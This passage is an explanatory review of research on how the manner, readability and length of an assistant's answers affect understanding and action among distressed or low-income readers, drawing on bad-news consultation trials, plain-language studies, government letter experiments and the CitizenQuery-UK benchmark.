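If distress does interfere with memory, calming people down might help them remember. Dutch researchers tested this by randomly assigning 50 healthy women to watch one of two versions of a consultation about incurable cancer. In one version the doctor added 38 seconds of supportive remarks, such as "No matter what happens, we won't ever abandon you". *During bad news consultation, patients remember more when doctor is empathic*, an account by NIVEL, the institute that ran the research, describes one experiment that led to two papers, so the papers aren't independent evidence.

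Sep and colleagues (2014), in *The power of clinicians' affective communication*, analysed the women's skin conductance, a sign of physical arousal. It rose in both groups after the diagnosis, then fell further among those who heard the reassurance, who also recalled more. Van Osch, Sep and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing patients’ anxiety and uncertainty, and improving recall in bad news consultations*, found that the reassured women felt less anxious and less uncertain and remembered more, especially about the prognosis. But the fall in anxiety and uncertainty did not explain the better recall. The supportive remarks may have helped in some other way, for example by giving the women time to take in what they had heard.

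The abstracts of the two papers give no effect size for recall, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues, 2020) lists a p-value of 0.035 for the skin-conductance paper in its survey of earlier research. If that value came from an ordinary comparison of two groups of 25, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.2.

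A similar Italian experiment with 60 healthy women, also summarised by van der Velden and colleagues, found no difference in recall between viewers who heard reassurance and those who did not. An experiment of that size would miss a true difference of 0.6 standard deviations more than a third of the time, so it does not refute the Dutch result. *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research*, a review of studies with stand-in patients, describes fairly consistent benefits of emotional support for trust and satisfaction, but inconsistent effects on recall.

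These trials don't show that an assistant should open every reply with comforting words. The women heard a doctor promise to stay with a patient, which a chatbot can't do. The 38 seconds of speech come to about 90 words when written out, almost two-thirds the length of the whole direct reply. A single sympathetic sentence would add much less, but none of the trials tested one.

#### A supposed chatbot that delivers bad news

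Mayer, Swysen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, compared spoken and written bad news. They gave 163 healthy people, mostly young women, a pretend diagnosis of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder. Participants spoke to a human physician in person or by video, typed to a chatbot, or spoke to an animated avatar. All four versions followed the same script. A researcher secretly operated the chatbot and the avatar, so participants in those two groups only believed they were dealing with an AI.

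| | Average stress rating | Correct on open questions | Correct on closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in person | 63.3 | 43% | 93% |
| Human by video | 63.7 | 41% | 96% |
| Text chatbot | 51.1 | 39% | 86% |
| Avatar | 53.0 | 43% | 94% |

People who dealt with the supposed AI reported less stress than those who dealt with a human, but they did not remember more. The chatbot group did worst on closed questions, significantly worse than the video and avatar groups. This suggests that users can be calm without being well informed, and that a team cannot rely on low distress in place of a comprehension test.

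Participants using the chatbot had to read and type, saw only a still picture of the physician and heard no voice, so Mayer and colleagues cannot say which of these differences from the other versions lowered the scores. They collected the data in 2022, before most people had used a modern chatbot. All the participants also knew that the diagnosis was pretend, and on average they rated the situation's credibility below the middle of the scale.

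### Money worries

People who ask about benefits are often short of money, and some psychologists believe this alone changes how they think. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* sets out the two main claims of scarcity theory. The first is that scarcity acts as a "bandwidth tax", leaving people less mental capacity for other things. The second is that it causes tunnelling, in which people concentrate on the scarce resource and neglect other information. For example, someone who urgently needs cash might study the size of a payday loan and miss the interest rate.

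Several kinds of research support a link between money worries and weaker attention or self-control. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* describes a study in which Brazilian farmers who had lost income showed weaker attention and impulse control on a Stroop test, which typically asks people to name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself. It also describes an experiment in which people prompted to think about scarcity paid attention less selectively, and a survey in which students who felt short of money reported less self-control.

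The farmers' result is the closest to a benefit claimant's situation, because their losses were real. But a drought or failed crop can also bring illness, poor sleep and family conflict, so lack of money may not have been the direct cause. Experiments can avoid that problem, but they often create scarcity artificially. *Tunneling, cognitive load and time orientation and their relations with dietary behavior* describes one in which 120 people with obesity read a story about losing income, then gave more weight to money and food they could have at once. Some attempts to repeat scarcity experiments have clearly succeeded, and others have clearly failed. A developer should not assume that every poor user has a measurable loss of reading ability.

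If tunnelling is real, it could help readers notice some sentences in a reply and make them miss others. A claimant worried about rent may immediately spot "you can challenge this decision", since it offers a way to get the money, but miss the warning that a challenge can also reduce an award. The direct reply puts that warning last, which could seriously harm someone who already receives part of the benefit.

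### The three-message rule

Crisis-communication trainers often teach that people under stress can take in only three short messages. A popular version is the 27/9/3 rule, under which a spokesperson should give three messages in 27 words and nine seconds. The American risk-communication specialist Vincent Covello popularised it as part of message mapping, a method in which officials prepare answers before an emergency.

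The numbers come from news coverage. A typical quotation in print was about 27 words long, a typical broadcast soundbite lasted about nine seconds, and reports carried about three messages. These figures describe how much of an official's statement an editor is likely to keep, not how much a frightened person can understand. There appears to be no experiment that gave stressed people different numbers of messages and found that three was the limit.

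Research on memory gives the rule only loose support. Three items is within the normal range for working memory, so a limit of three would not be specific to stress. The average loss that Shields and colleagues found is also too small to suggest that stress suddenly cuts people's capacity to three. A day after the bad news, students in Visser and colleagues' experiment scored the equivalent of about six complete answers on ten open questions. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed maximum of three, although the students might have recalled fewer facts without the questions to prompt them, and watching a video is less stressful than receiving a diagnosis.

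The rule is still a sensible reminder to decide what matters most, but it becomes harmful if a developer treats it as a reason to delete facts. The direct reply contains at least eight points, and cutting it to three would probably remove the fact that late requests can succeed, which is what a claimant who opens the letter after five weeks most needs to know.

### From calm readers to distressed ones

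Most teams will test an assistant's replies on people who are reasonably calm. If the earlier invented figures (99% and 95% of readers finding the deadline) came from such a test, a developer would still need to find out how much the direct reply helps people in distress.

That benefit could be larger or smaller, as two examples with invented numbers show. If distress mainly makes demanding text harder to cope with, perhaps 96 distressed readers would find the deadline in the direct reply and 76 in the buried one, a difference of 20 points. If distress makes many people close the chat before reading properly, the figures might be 60 and 58, and a better reply would hardly help. The larger losses on hard memory tasks make the first pattern more plausible, but nobody has shown that they carry over to reading.

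A test on calm readers is more reliable for rejecting a reply than for approving one. If a tenth of calm readers misunderstand a deadline in the reply, at least as many distressed readers probably will too, unless fear makes them concentrate harder. But some distressed readers may misunderstand it even if every calm reader gets it right. Calm readers can also score so close to 100% on two versions of a reply that the test shows no difference, even though one version would work much better in a crisis.

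Limited literacy poses a similar problem. Researchers could solve it more easily, by recruiting people who read poorly and reporting their results separately, but they often have not. McCaffery and colleagues reviewed 97 trials of patient decision aids and found that 90% did not report users' health literacy. In one before-and-after study of a prostate cancer aid that did report it, knowledge rose by 2.05 points out of ten among men with inadequate literacy and by 1.27 among the rest. The review gives no statistical test of that difference, and people who start with less knowledge have more room to improve. Trials of rewritten texts, which the next section describes, offer more evidence on weak readers than on distressed ones.

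To find out whether manner matters more in distress, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment, randomly assigning people to a stressful or a neutral task and then to the direct or the buried reply. None of the studies above did this. The laboratory experiments varied stress, but their participants did not read official information. The reassurance trials varied what the doctor said, but everyone heard that the cancer was incurable. Mayer and colleagues varied the format and kept the script the same.

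An experiment of this kind would need to be large because it would estimate the difference between two differences, and random variation in all four groups adds to the uncertainty. If a trial on calm readers needs 400 people to show that the direct reply works better, a trial to show that distress doubles that advantage would need about 1,600, half of them put under stress.

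## Plain language and its effect on understanding and action

Plain language is writing whose readers can find what they need, understand it and use it. The International Plain Language Federation adopted the full definition, which also covers structure and design, in 2014 (*What is plain language?*). In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) based its standard ISO 24495-1 on this definition, and governments can write that standard into contracts.

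ISO's *Plain language* turns the definition into four principles: readers get what they need, and they can easily find it, understand it and use it. "Readers" includes people who skim a text or listen to it through a device. The standard distinguishes plain language, which suits a general audience, from easy language, which is for people who have difficulty reading, for example because of a health condition or a lack of fluency. An assistant's answers could therefore meet the standard and still be too hard for some vulnerable users to understand.

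Whether a text is plain depends on its readers, so examining the text alone cannot settle the question. Testing on readers takes time and money, so many organisations instead use a readability formula, which scores a text on features such as word and sentence length. ISO contrasts plain language with "mechanical measures such as readability formulas".

### How a readability formula works

SMOG, short for Simple Measure of Gobbledygook, is a common formula for health information. McLaughlin (1969), in *SMOG Grading*, set out these steps:

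1. Take ten consecutive sentences from near the start of a text, ten from the middle and ten from near the end.
2. Count every word of three or more syllables, including repeats.
3. Take the square root of the count and add 3.

The result is the US school grade a reader must have reached to understand the text fully. Pupils in grade 8 are about 13 years old, grade 12 is the last year of high school, and grades 13 to 16 are years of college.

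The count reflects the length of sentences as well as words, because a longer sentence has room for more long words. McLaughlin argued that long words make reading harder because they tend to have precise meanings that take effort to identify, and that long sentences do so because readers must hold several parts in memory before combining them. To convert counts into grades, McLaughlin used 390 school reading passages with published figures for the average reading grade of children who could answer every question about a passage. The formula predicts a passage's grade to within 1.5 grades about two-thirds of the time.

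For texts with fewer than 30 sentences, Harvard's Center for Health Communication's *SMOG Readability Formula* recommends scaling the count up as if there were 30. Here are two sentences about a refused benefit:

> Applications for mandatory reconsideration must arrive within one month of the decision date.

> Your form must reach the office within one month of the date on your letter.

The sentence about applications has four long words ("applications", "mandatory", "reconsideration" and "decision"). Thirty sentences like it would have 120. The square root of 120 is about 11, and adding 3 gives a score of grade 14. The sentence about the form has no long words, so it scores grade 3.

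Most people would find the grade 3 sentence easier, but the score doesn't measure whether it is useful. If the sentence ended "by the end of the time they gave you", it would still score grade 3, but the reader would no longer know the deadline. As written, it leaves out the term "mandatory reconsideration", which a claimant may need in order to find the right form. Adding "This is called mandatory reconsideration" would supply the term, but that sentence scores almost grade 11.

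A readability score does not measure where the answer appears in a reply. In the earlier example, the direct reply scores about grade 12 and the buried reply about grade 13, a gap smaller than the formula's usual error. Moving the deadline to the top or bottom of either reply would not change its score, because the count of long words would stay the same. Neither reply has more than ten sentences, and McLaughlin found that predictions were much less accurate for samples of fewer than 30 sentences. A developer who scores an assistant's replies one at a time will therefore get unreliable numbers.

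### The Readability Study

A readability formula can predict which texts people will find hard, but this doesn't show that lowering a text's score would make it easier. Difficult subjects often involve long words, and they may stay difficult after a writer replaces those words. Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Readability Study*, a randomised trial with 2,235 adults in Australia.

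The participants read about two conditions, sciatica (nerve pain that runs down the leg) and osteoarthritis of the knee. The researchers wrote a version of each text at SMOG grade 14, then revised it to grades 12, 10 and 8 by shortening sentences, replacing long words and turning some passages into bullet points. They kept the length, key messages, tone and font size the same and added no pictures, so the trial tested the difficulty of words and sentences almost in isolation. Each participant read both texts at one grade and answered seven questions after each.

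| Average score | Grade 8 | Grade 10 | Grade 12 | Grade 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (out of 14) | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Ease of reading, as rated by readers (out of 7) | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Trust in the information (out of 10) | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The version people read made no detectable difference to what they knew, and they did not find the grade 8 version noticeably easier to read. After adjustment for age, education and other differences, readers of the grade 14 version scored 0.08 points lower than readers of the grade 8 version (95% confidence interval from 0.35 lower to 0.19 higher). The trial was large enough to rule out all but a tiny benefit, since even at the favourable end of that range, cutting six grades would gain readers about a third of one question.

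Health literacy mattered far more than which version participants read. The researchers measured it by asking four questions about a made-up medicine label, and 28% of participants got more than one wrong. These participants scored about two points lower on the knowledge test than those who got all four right, and the easier versions did not narrow the gap.

The participants did learn something from reading the texts. On the eight questions that Mac and colleagues also scored before the reading, the average rose from 3.3 to about 4.5.

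One possible explanation is that readability formulas count the wrong things. They treat "hospital" as a long word because it has three syllables, but not "lien", though far more people know what a hospital is. Splitting a sentence can also remove a word such as "because" or "unless", which leaves readers to work out the connection themselves.

The participants belonged to an online research panel and had no particular reason to care about sciatica. Few had left school early, and about 90% said they were confident filling in medical forms. Nobody read a version below a grade 8 reading level, although one US health agency recommends grade 5 or 6 for adults with low health literacy. Text at that level might still help the weakest readers. The trial also did not test people in distress.

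The result is still a warning for developers of assistants, who can easily instruct a language model to write at a grade 8 level. If the model only shortens words and sentences, it will make almost exactly the revision that failed in this trial. A grade-level target is also vague unless the formula is specified. Mac and colleagues note that Flesch-Kincaid, another popular formula, can give a grade two or three levels too low.

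### Rewriting a whole text

Trials of complete rewrites have had better results. Mac and colleagues cite several in which people understood a simplified consent form better than the standard one. In one, by Benatar and colleagues (2012), the reading level fell only from grade 12 to grade 10, but the researchers also changed the content and added diagrams and tables. In another, Davis and colleagues (1996) tested a vaccine leaflet that was much shorter than the original and included instructional pictures.

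After a hospital introduced simplified discharge summaries, fewer patients phoned their care providers or had to come back. The simpler summaries may have caused this, but the researchers did not randomly assign patients to a version, so something else that changed at the same time might explain it.

Medicine labels resemble an assistant's answers more closely, because they are short and tell the reader what to do. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies of these labels. People understood labels better when they gave explicit times, used everyday words, showed numbers as numerals and were in the reader's own language. Abbreviations, medical jargon and several steps on one line made mistakes more likely.

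One of the 28 studies was a randomised experiment with 202 adults who spoke little English. The researchers gave some of them standard label instructions and others a rewritten version in their own language. The rewritten labels named four times of day (morning, noon, evening and bedtime) and used "pills" instead of "tablets" and "2" instead of "two". Participants then put pills into a tray to show when they would take them, and those with the rewritten labels did significantly better. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the translation from that of the wording, because the labels differed in both.

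Explicit times probably help because they remove a step for the reader. Someone told to take a medicine "twice daily" has to decide when, but "morning and bedtime" gives the times. Similarly, a claimant told that a form must arrive "within one month of the date on your decision letter" has to find the date and count forward. An assistant could ask for that date and give the last day the form can arrive. This would prevent counting errors but would hardly change the reply's SMOG score.

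#### Why a package can work when one ingredient does not

A change can only help readers who would otherwise have failed at the step it improves. Suppose half of readers find the deadline in a reply and 90% of those understand it, so 45% of all readers know the deadline. Shorter words might raise understanding from 90% to 95%, which would bring the total to 47.5%. A better layout might instead raise the share who find the deadline from 50% to 80%, which would bring the total to 72%. Both changes together would bring it to 76%. These invented figures show how shorter words could add little on their own and still be worth including in a rewrite.

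The benefit may come from only one of the changes, such as cutting irrelevant material, with the others contributing nothing. It may also come from better information in the rewritten text. The consent form trial changed the content as well as the wording, so part of its effect may be due to the content.

The developers of an assistant need to know which explanation is right, because a new model may keep the short words and lose the layout. A team writing a single leaflet can adopt all the changes together without knowing. The evidence on labels also doesn't show developers how to protect the weakest readers. Maghroudi and colleagues found that most of the studies considered health literacy, but none tested how particular features of the text affected people with different levels of it.

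### Official letters and forms in real use

People can understand a text and still not act on it. Three research teams have measured what people in the United States did after receiving official messages.

In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), Bhargava and Manoli worked with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to test letters about the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which pays cash to workers on low incomes. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah studied the forms that New York City police give to people accused of minor offences. In *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (2022), Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues tested letters and text messages in California about the EITC and the state's smaller version of it.

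| Study | Change | Outcome | Without the change | With the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and Manoli | Simpler notice and worksheet | Claimed the credit | 14% | 23% | +9 points |
| Bhargava and Manoli | Possible amount added to the simple notice | Claimed the credit | 23% | 31% | +8 points |
| Bhargava and Manoli | Information flyer added to the simple notice | Claimed the credit | 23% | About 19% | −4 points |
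| Fishbane and colleagues | Redesigned court form | Missed the court date | 47% | 40.8% | −6.2 points |
| Fishbane and colleagues | Text reminders | Missed the court date | 37.9% | 29.9% | −8 points |
| Linos and colleagues | Changes to letters for people who had not filed a return in three years | Claimed the credit | About 2.4% | About 2.4% | None detected |

#### The tax-credit notices

Bhargava and Manoli's experiment covered 35,050 people in California who had filed a tax return for 2009 and appeared to qualify for the credit but had not claimed it, even after a reminder. To claim it, they only had to sign a worksheet and return it in a stamped envelope. Those who did received $511 on average.

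The complex notice had two pages of dense text, some of which repeated eligibility rules from the worksheet. The simple notice had one page, a prominent headline and larger type. The complex worksheet asked extra questions, although tax records showed that every recipient met the conditions. The complex notice lowered the response rate by 6 points, the complex worksheet by 4, and both together by 9. Each of these changes made a difference by itself, unlike shorter words in the Readability Study.

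A separate online survey of about 2,800 people, who each looked at one of the mailings, suggests why. The share who answered a comprehension question correctly was 18 percentage points lower with the complex notice than with the simple one, and people said they had read the complex one less carefully. But they were not willing to pay a tax preparer more to fill in the form than people shown the simple notice were, so they probably did not see claiming as harder work.

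The 9-point difference may overstate the benefit of clear writing. Only months earlier, the recipients had ignored a notice almost identical to the complex one, so the simple notice may have attracted attention partly because it looked new.

Two additions to the simple notice had opposite effects. A headline giving the maximum payment, such as "up to $457" for people without children, raised the response by 8 points. A flyer with a chart of payments and a list of myths and facts lowered it by 4. Both added information about the credit, but the headline answered an obvious question in a few words, while the flyer was another page to read.

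#### The court summons

New York's old summons form gave the most space to the offence and to details such as the defendant's height and hair colour. The court date was near the bottom. Defendants had to turn the form over to learn that missing the date would lead to an arrest warrant. The new form put the date and place of the hearing near the top and the warning in bold on the front.

Fishbane and colleagues could not randomly assign the forms, but police officers switched to the new form at different times, often when they had used up an old pad. The researchers therefore compared people who received a summons just before an officer switched with people who received one just after. The two groups were similar in their past summonses and types of offence, so the new form is the most likely reason for the 6-point fall in missed court dates.

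The researchers also asked 725 New Yorkers to imagine receiving a summons and, after a short distraction, to recall what it said. Of those who saw the new form, 38% remembered the court date, compared with 19% of those who saw the old one. This 19-point gain is three times the fall in missed court dates. Real defendants could reread the form, which would have narrowed the gap between the two versions, and some who knew the date still did not go. A developer should therefore expect a gain on a comprehension test to produce a smaller change in what people do.

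The text reminders went to a random selection of people who had received the new form and given the police a phone number. They reduced missed dates by a further 8 points, so a clear form alone had not been enough for everyone.

In another experiment, Fishbane and colleagues showed both forms to 301 members of the public, and only 49% thought that people with the new form would be more likely to remember their court date. Among 145 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and other professionals, 86% thought so. Developers should therefore not rely on opinions about which version is clearer, because a team that asked ordinary people to choose between two replies could reject the better one.

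#### Letters that changed nothing

Linos and colleagues ran six randomised trials in 2018 and 2019, the largest with more than a million people. They varied the sender, wording and format of the messages. Some messages mentioned the amount of money, and others offered free help with tax returns. None meaningfully affected whether people filed a return or claimed the credit.

At least some people read the messages, since about 10% of those who received a text opened the link, a high rate for unsolicited messages. Even when researchers in one trial used earnings records to select households that could expect an average of $2,715, they found no effect.

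### What separates success from failure

Bhargava and Manoli compared a clear letter with an unclear one, while Linos and colleagues mainly compared a message with no message. The second study's results show that informing people was not enough, but they do not show that clear and unclear messages work equally well. Linos and colleagues also compared formal letters with informal ones and found no difference, though both kinds used simple language.

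The recipients also had very different amounts of work left to do. Those in Bhargava and Manoli's experiment had already filed a tax return and only had to sign and post a worksheet. Many of the people in the study by Linos and colleagues did not normally file returns and would have had to file one to get the money. Linos and colleagues think this is the main reason their messages failed.

How much a clearer letter increases action can depend on how hard the task is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clearer letter raises the share of people who understand what to do from 50% to 70%. If 60% of those who understand complete an easy task, the share who act rises from 30% to 42%. If only 5% can complete a hard task, it rises from 2.5% to 3.5%. The gain in understanding is the same, but action increases by 12 percentage points for the easy task and by one for the hard task.

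Challenging the refusal of a disability benefit is harder than signing a worksheet but easier than filing a first tax return. The claimant has to explain in writing why the decision is wrong, which may be difficult for someone who is ill or writes poorly. The direct reply makes the deadline easier to find but helps little with the explanation. A local adviser's phone number might help some claimants more than any change in wording, but including it would add a fact rather than change the manner of the answer.

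There is weak evidence that people on low incomes gain more from clear forms. In Bhargava and Manoli's experiment, among people with children or other dependents, simplification helped low earners most. The new summons reduced missed court dates by 8 percentage points in New York's poorest neighbourhoods and by 5.7 elsewhere, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The field experiments have a great advantage over a test on an online panel because the people in them had real money or a real arrest warrant at stake, and many were poor. But nobody measured their distress, and people, not AI assistants, wrote all the letters and forms. Unlike readers of official letters, users of an assistant have asked a question and are probably willing to read at least the start of the answer. If the simple tax notice worked mainly by getting people to read it at all, a similar change to an assistant's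 replies would achieve less. On the other hand, a chat reply is easier to lose once the user closes the app than a summons that can stay on the kitchen table until the court date.

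## Answer length

In the tax-credit experiment, the headline and the flyer both made the mailing longer, but the headline increased claims and the flyer reduced them. Word count alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer will help the reader.

The buried reply about the refused disability benefit is 95 words longer than the direct one. Its opening disclaimer and closing referral account for 35 of those words, and much of the rest is roundabout phrasing such as "it may also be possible to phone". A reply of the same length would have no padding if the extra 95 words explained how to set out reasons for disagreeing with the decision.

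### Long answers and padded answers

Some extra material is worth including. A necessary condition, such as the rule on late requests, changes what some readers should do. A useful next step, such as which form to use, helps readers act on the answer. Repetition and loosely related facts usually do neither. For example, the number of people who receive Personal Independence Payment would not help anyone challenge a refusal.

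The same sentence can be padding for one reader and essential for another, as with the warning about lower awards. Developers therefore cannot always identify padding without knowing who might be asking.

To find ways of shortening replies and saving energy, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this extra material language models produce in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*. They labelled 500 replies from ten models to general questions. The core answer made up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information 21%, explanations 11.5%, and pleasantries such as offers of further help 5%. About 18% was irrelevant, which leaves roughly 2% for repetition, though this figure is uncertain because annotators disagreed most about that category.

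The researchers also tried telling models to write less. The instruction "Answer briefly" shortened replies by about 38% on average, and "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened them by about 60%. The shorter replies generally shared more of their wording with the reference answers, mainly because they contained less other text. But the models sometimes cut too much. When told to leave out conversational remarks, Google's Gemma 2 sometimes left out explanations and additional information as well.

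These were older and mostly small models, and current ones probably produce much less irrelevant text. Many of the questions also had simple answers, such as how many metres there are in 29 centimetres. Questions about benefits tend to have more exceptions, so telling a model to give the minimal answer is riskier for them.

### The CitizenQuery-UK benchmark

CitizenQuery-UK is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. It measures the accuracy and verbosity of answers about British government services. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a research organisation in London, released it with academic and NASA researchers in February 2026. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe building it from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. A language model wrote questions in the style of online forum posts and a reference answer to each based on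 the official page, producing 22,066 question-and-answer pairs.

The team tested 11 models, though not on the whole collection. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. The scoring works as follows:

1. A small classifier sets aside replies that decline to answer.
2. A language model splits each remaining reply into separate claims. It has already split the reference answer into separate facts in the same way.
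3. The same model acts as a judge and decides whether the reference facts support each claim.

Suppose the reference answer has *k* facts and the reply makes *n* claims, of which the judge accepts *s*. The benchmark then calculates four numbers:

- precision = *s* / *n*
- recall = *s* / *k*, with a maximum of 1
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- verbosity = *n* − *k*

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. A verbosity of +5 means the reply contains five more claims than the reference answer.

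Every model's answers contained more claims than the reference answers, even though the instructions printed by Majithia and colleagues specify "a concise, factual response". When the models were given no example answers, average verbosity ranged from +5.4 for Gemini 3 Flash to +16.6 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Claude also had the highest average F1, at 0.87, and Kimi K2 had the lowest, at 0.75. The models seldom declined to answer.

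#### What a score of 0.87 implies

Claude could be so verbose and still score so well only if the judge accepted many of its extra claims. Suppose a reference answer has ten facts and Claude's reply, at its average excess, makes 26.6 claims. If the judge accepted only ten of them, with a recall of 1, precision would be 10/26.6, or 0.38, and F1 would be 0.55. With the same recall, an F1 of 0.87 requires a precision of 0.77, so the judge must have accepted about 20 of the 26.6 claims.

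Ten facts cannot support 20 entirely separate claims, so either much of the excess restated the same facts, perhaps in finer pieces, or the judge was lenient. Assuming a different number of facts makes little difference to this conclusion. With an excess of 16.6 claims and an F1 of 0.87, the judge must have accepted more claims than there were facts unless the reference answer had about 55 facts or more. The reference answers average only 499 characters, or roughly 80 words, so few can have contained that many.

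Majithia and colleagues compared 100 sampled outputs from the different stages with human judgements. They report that the split claims rarely overlapped and that the judge model's decisions mostly matched people's. It is hard to see how both findings could hold for Claude's longest replies. The researchers describe these replies as containing tables and "repeated or loosely related information", which supports the first explanation. Leniency is also plausible, because the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model and one of the 11 under test.

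#### What the score misses

The recall formula counts accepted claims, not how many different reference facts a reply covers. If a question had ten reference facts and a reply stated one of them ten times, the reply would get a perfect F1 as long as the splitting step kept all ten claims. A reply could therefore repeat the deadline and omit the rule about late requests without lowering its score.

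The score can also penalise an answer for including a necessary condition. The judge compares claims with the short reference answer, not the full GOV.UK page, so a true exception missing from the reference answer counts as unsupported and adds to the verbosity figure. The reference answers also have flaws. One that the researchers print gives the usual time for a tax refund as three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" with bank details.

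CitizenQuery-UK is still useful for comparing how much different models write about the same service. However, the models it tested answered from memory, while GOV.UK Chat retrieves official pages first. No one tested whether readers could use the answers, either.

### Whether shorter answers are less accurate

The Open Data Institute said in its announcement that accuracy dropped when researchers experimented with "forcing models to be more concise and direct". If this were generally true, developers would have to choose between readable answers and accurate ones.

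The experiment was less direct than this description suggests. Majithia and colleagues ran the benchmark again after showing each model three example questions with answers. They set no new word limit, and all three example answers were longer than the average reference answer. Six of the 11 models made fewer claims than in the earlier run.

| Model | Verbosity without examples | Verbosity with examples | Change in F1 |
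|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +16.6 | +15.9 | −0.010 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | +14.2 | +12.5 | +0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +11.8 | +10.2 | −0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.4 | +5.0 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6.7 | +5.7 | −0.006 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.4 | +4.8 | −0.012 |

Five of the six models scored lower, which is the basis for the headline. But Claude lost only 0.01 and still made almost 16 claims too many, so its result doesn't show what happens when an answer is short. Llama 3.1 8B cut the most claims, 3.4 per reply, and lost 0.045. GPT-OSS-20B lost nearly as much after cutting 1.5. ChatGPT 5.2 cut slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B and gained 0.01, which could be chance in a sample of 500 questions.

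The other five models made more claims after seeing the examples, and four of them scored higher. Across all 11 models, average F1 barely changed, from 0.813 to 0.810. Score and length tended to rise and fall together, but the examples may have caused both changes, since they gave the models content and style to imitate, as well as length. The researchers call the relationship "indeterminate in our limited set of experiments", and a summary on the Open Data Institute's website says only that models "sometimes" make more errors when they give shorter answers.

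A fair test would ask a model to state the same facts in fewer words, then check whether it had left any out or got any wrong. Poddar and colleagues came closer by asking directly for shorter answers, but they measured overlap in wording, which can be high even when an answer is wrong. For example, "Your form must arrive within one month" and "Your form must arrive within two months" share most of their words.

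### Readers of short and long replies

Length may also affect whether people notice that an answer is wrong. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning puzzles, each with a reply from GPT-5, and asked whether the reply was correct. Eight replies were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had put an error in the final conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch.

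The replies ran from 42 to 150 words. The researchers sorted them into thirds by length and used a statistical model to estimate how often people judged the replies in each third correctly.

| Length of reply | Rejected a wrong reply | 95% confidence interval | Accepted a correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 12.7–42.2% | 71.5% |
| Medium | 54.2% | 36.2–71.3% | 81.1% |
| Long | 30.7% | 16.9–49.1% | 79.5% |

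People caught about twice as many planted errors in medium replies as in short ones. Even with medium replies, they caught only slightly more than the half they would have caught by guessing. With short and long replies they caught fewer than half, because they mostly accepted the conclusion.

The evidence that length caused the difference is weak. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, and each puzzle came with a reply of only one length. Seven planted errors were spread over three lengths, so each length had only two or three on average. If the errors in the medium replies were more obvious, the results would look much the same even if length had no effect. Friedman and colleagues adjusted for puzzle difficulty, but no such adjustment is reliable with so few puzzles. In a better experiment, researchers would write every reply at all three lengths and randomly assign people to one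 of them.

A developer should not aim for "medium" length in answers about benefits. The median reply in the experiment had 70 words. The direct reply about the refused benefit has about twice as many, and the buried reply is longer than any the participants saw. The participants were also professionals looking for mistakes in logic puzzles. A claimant in distress has less reason to suspect an error and may have no way to check for one.

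Evidence from AI tutoring favours shorter replies. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in a reply to a confused student was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds of further confusion. For example, if 60% of students showed understanding after replies of a given length, about 55% would be expected to after replies 100 words longer.

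Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after the researchers controlled for length. But they did not assign the reply lengths, so students with harder problems may have both received longer replies and remained confused.

### When longer messages work better

Emergency alerts provide the strongest evidence against making every message as short as possible. American officials can send a Wireless Emergency Alert to every compatible phone in a threatened area. For years these alerts were limited to 90 characters, or about 15 words. The limit rose to 360 characters in 2019 (Doermann, 2019, *Development of a Research-Based Short Message Creation Tool for Wildfire Emergencies*).

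Sutton (2015) summarised experiments, done before the change, that tested alerts about a tsunami, a gunman and a radiological device. People understood alerts of 90 or 140 characters less well than alerts of 1,380 characters. They were also more likely to want to look for further information after reading the shorter ones, which can delay people in getting to safety.

In *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages*, Sutton, Vos and colleagues (2018) asked 401 people, mostly Californians, to imagine that they were on holiday on the coast and had just received a tsunami warning. They randomly assigned each person one of four messages: an official warning from 2011, a clearer revision of it, a 140-character version, or the revision split into 11 short messages.

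People who saw the 140-character version rated their understanding at 4.27 out of 6, compared with 4.95 for those who saw the full revision. They were also less sure that the message would help them decide what to do (4.41 against 5.06). The full revision caused more fear (5.13 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale). Extra fear may be useful in a tsunami warning but could do harm in a reply about a benefit.

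Participants rated their own understanding rather than taking a test, so some may have felt better informed than they were. The longer version also contained more information, including the towns at risk and clearer instructions. The study therefore shows the value of including that information, but not that people understand the same information better when it is given in more words.

#### Completeness and length

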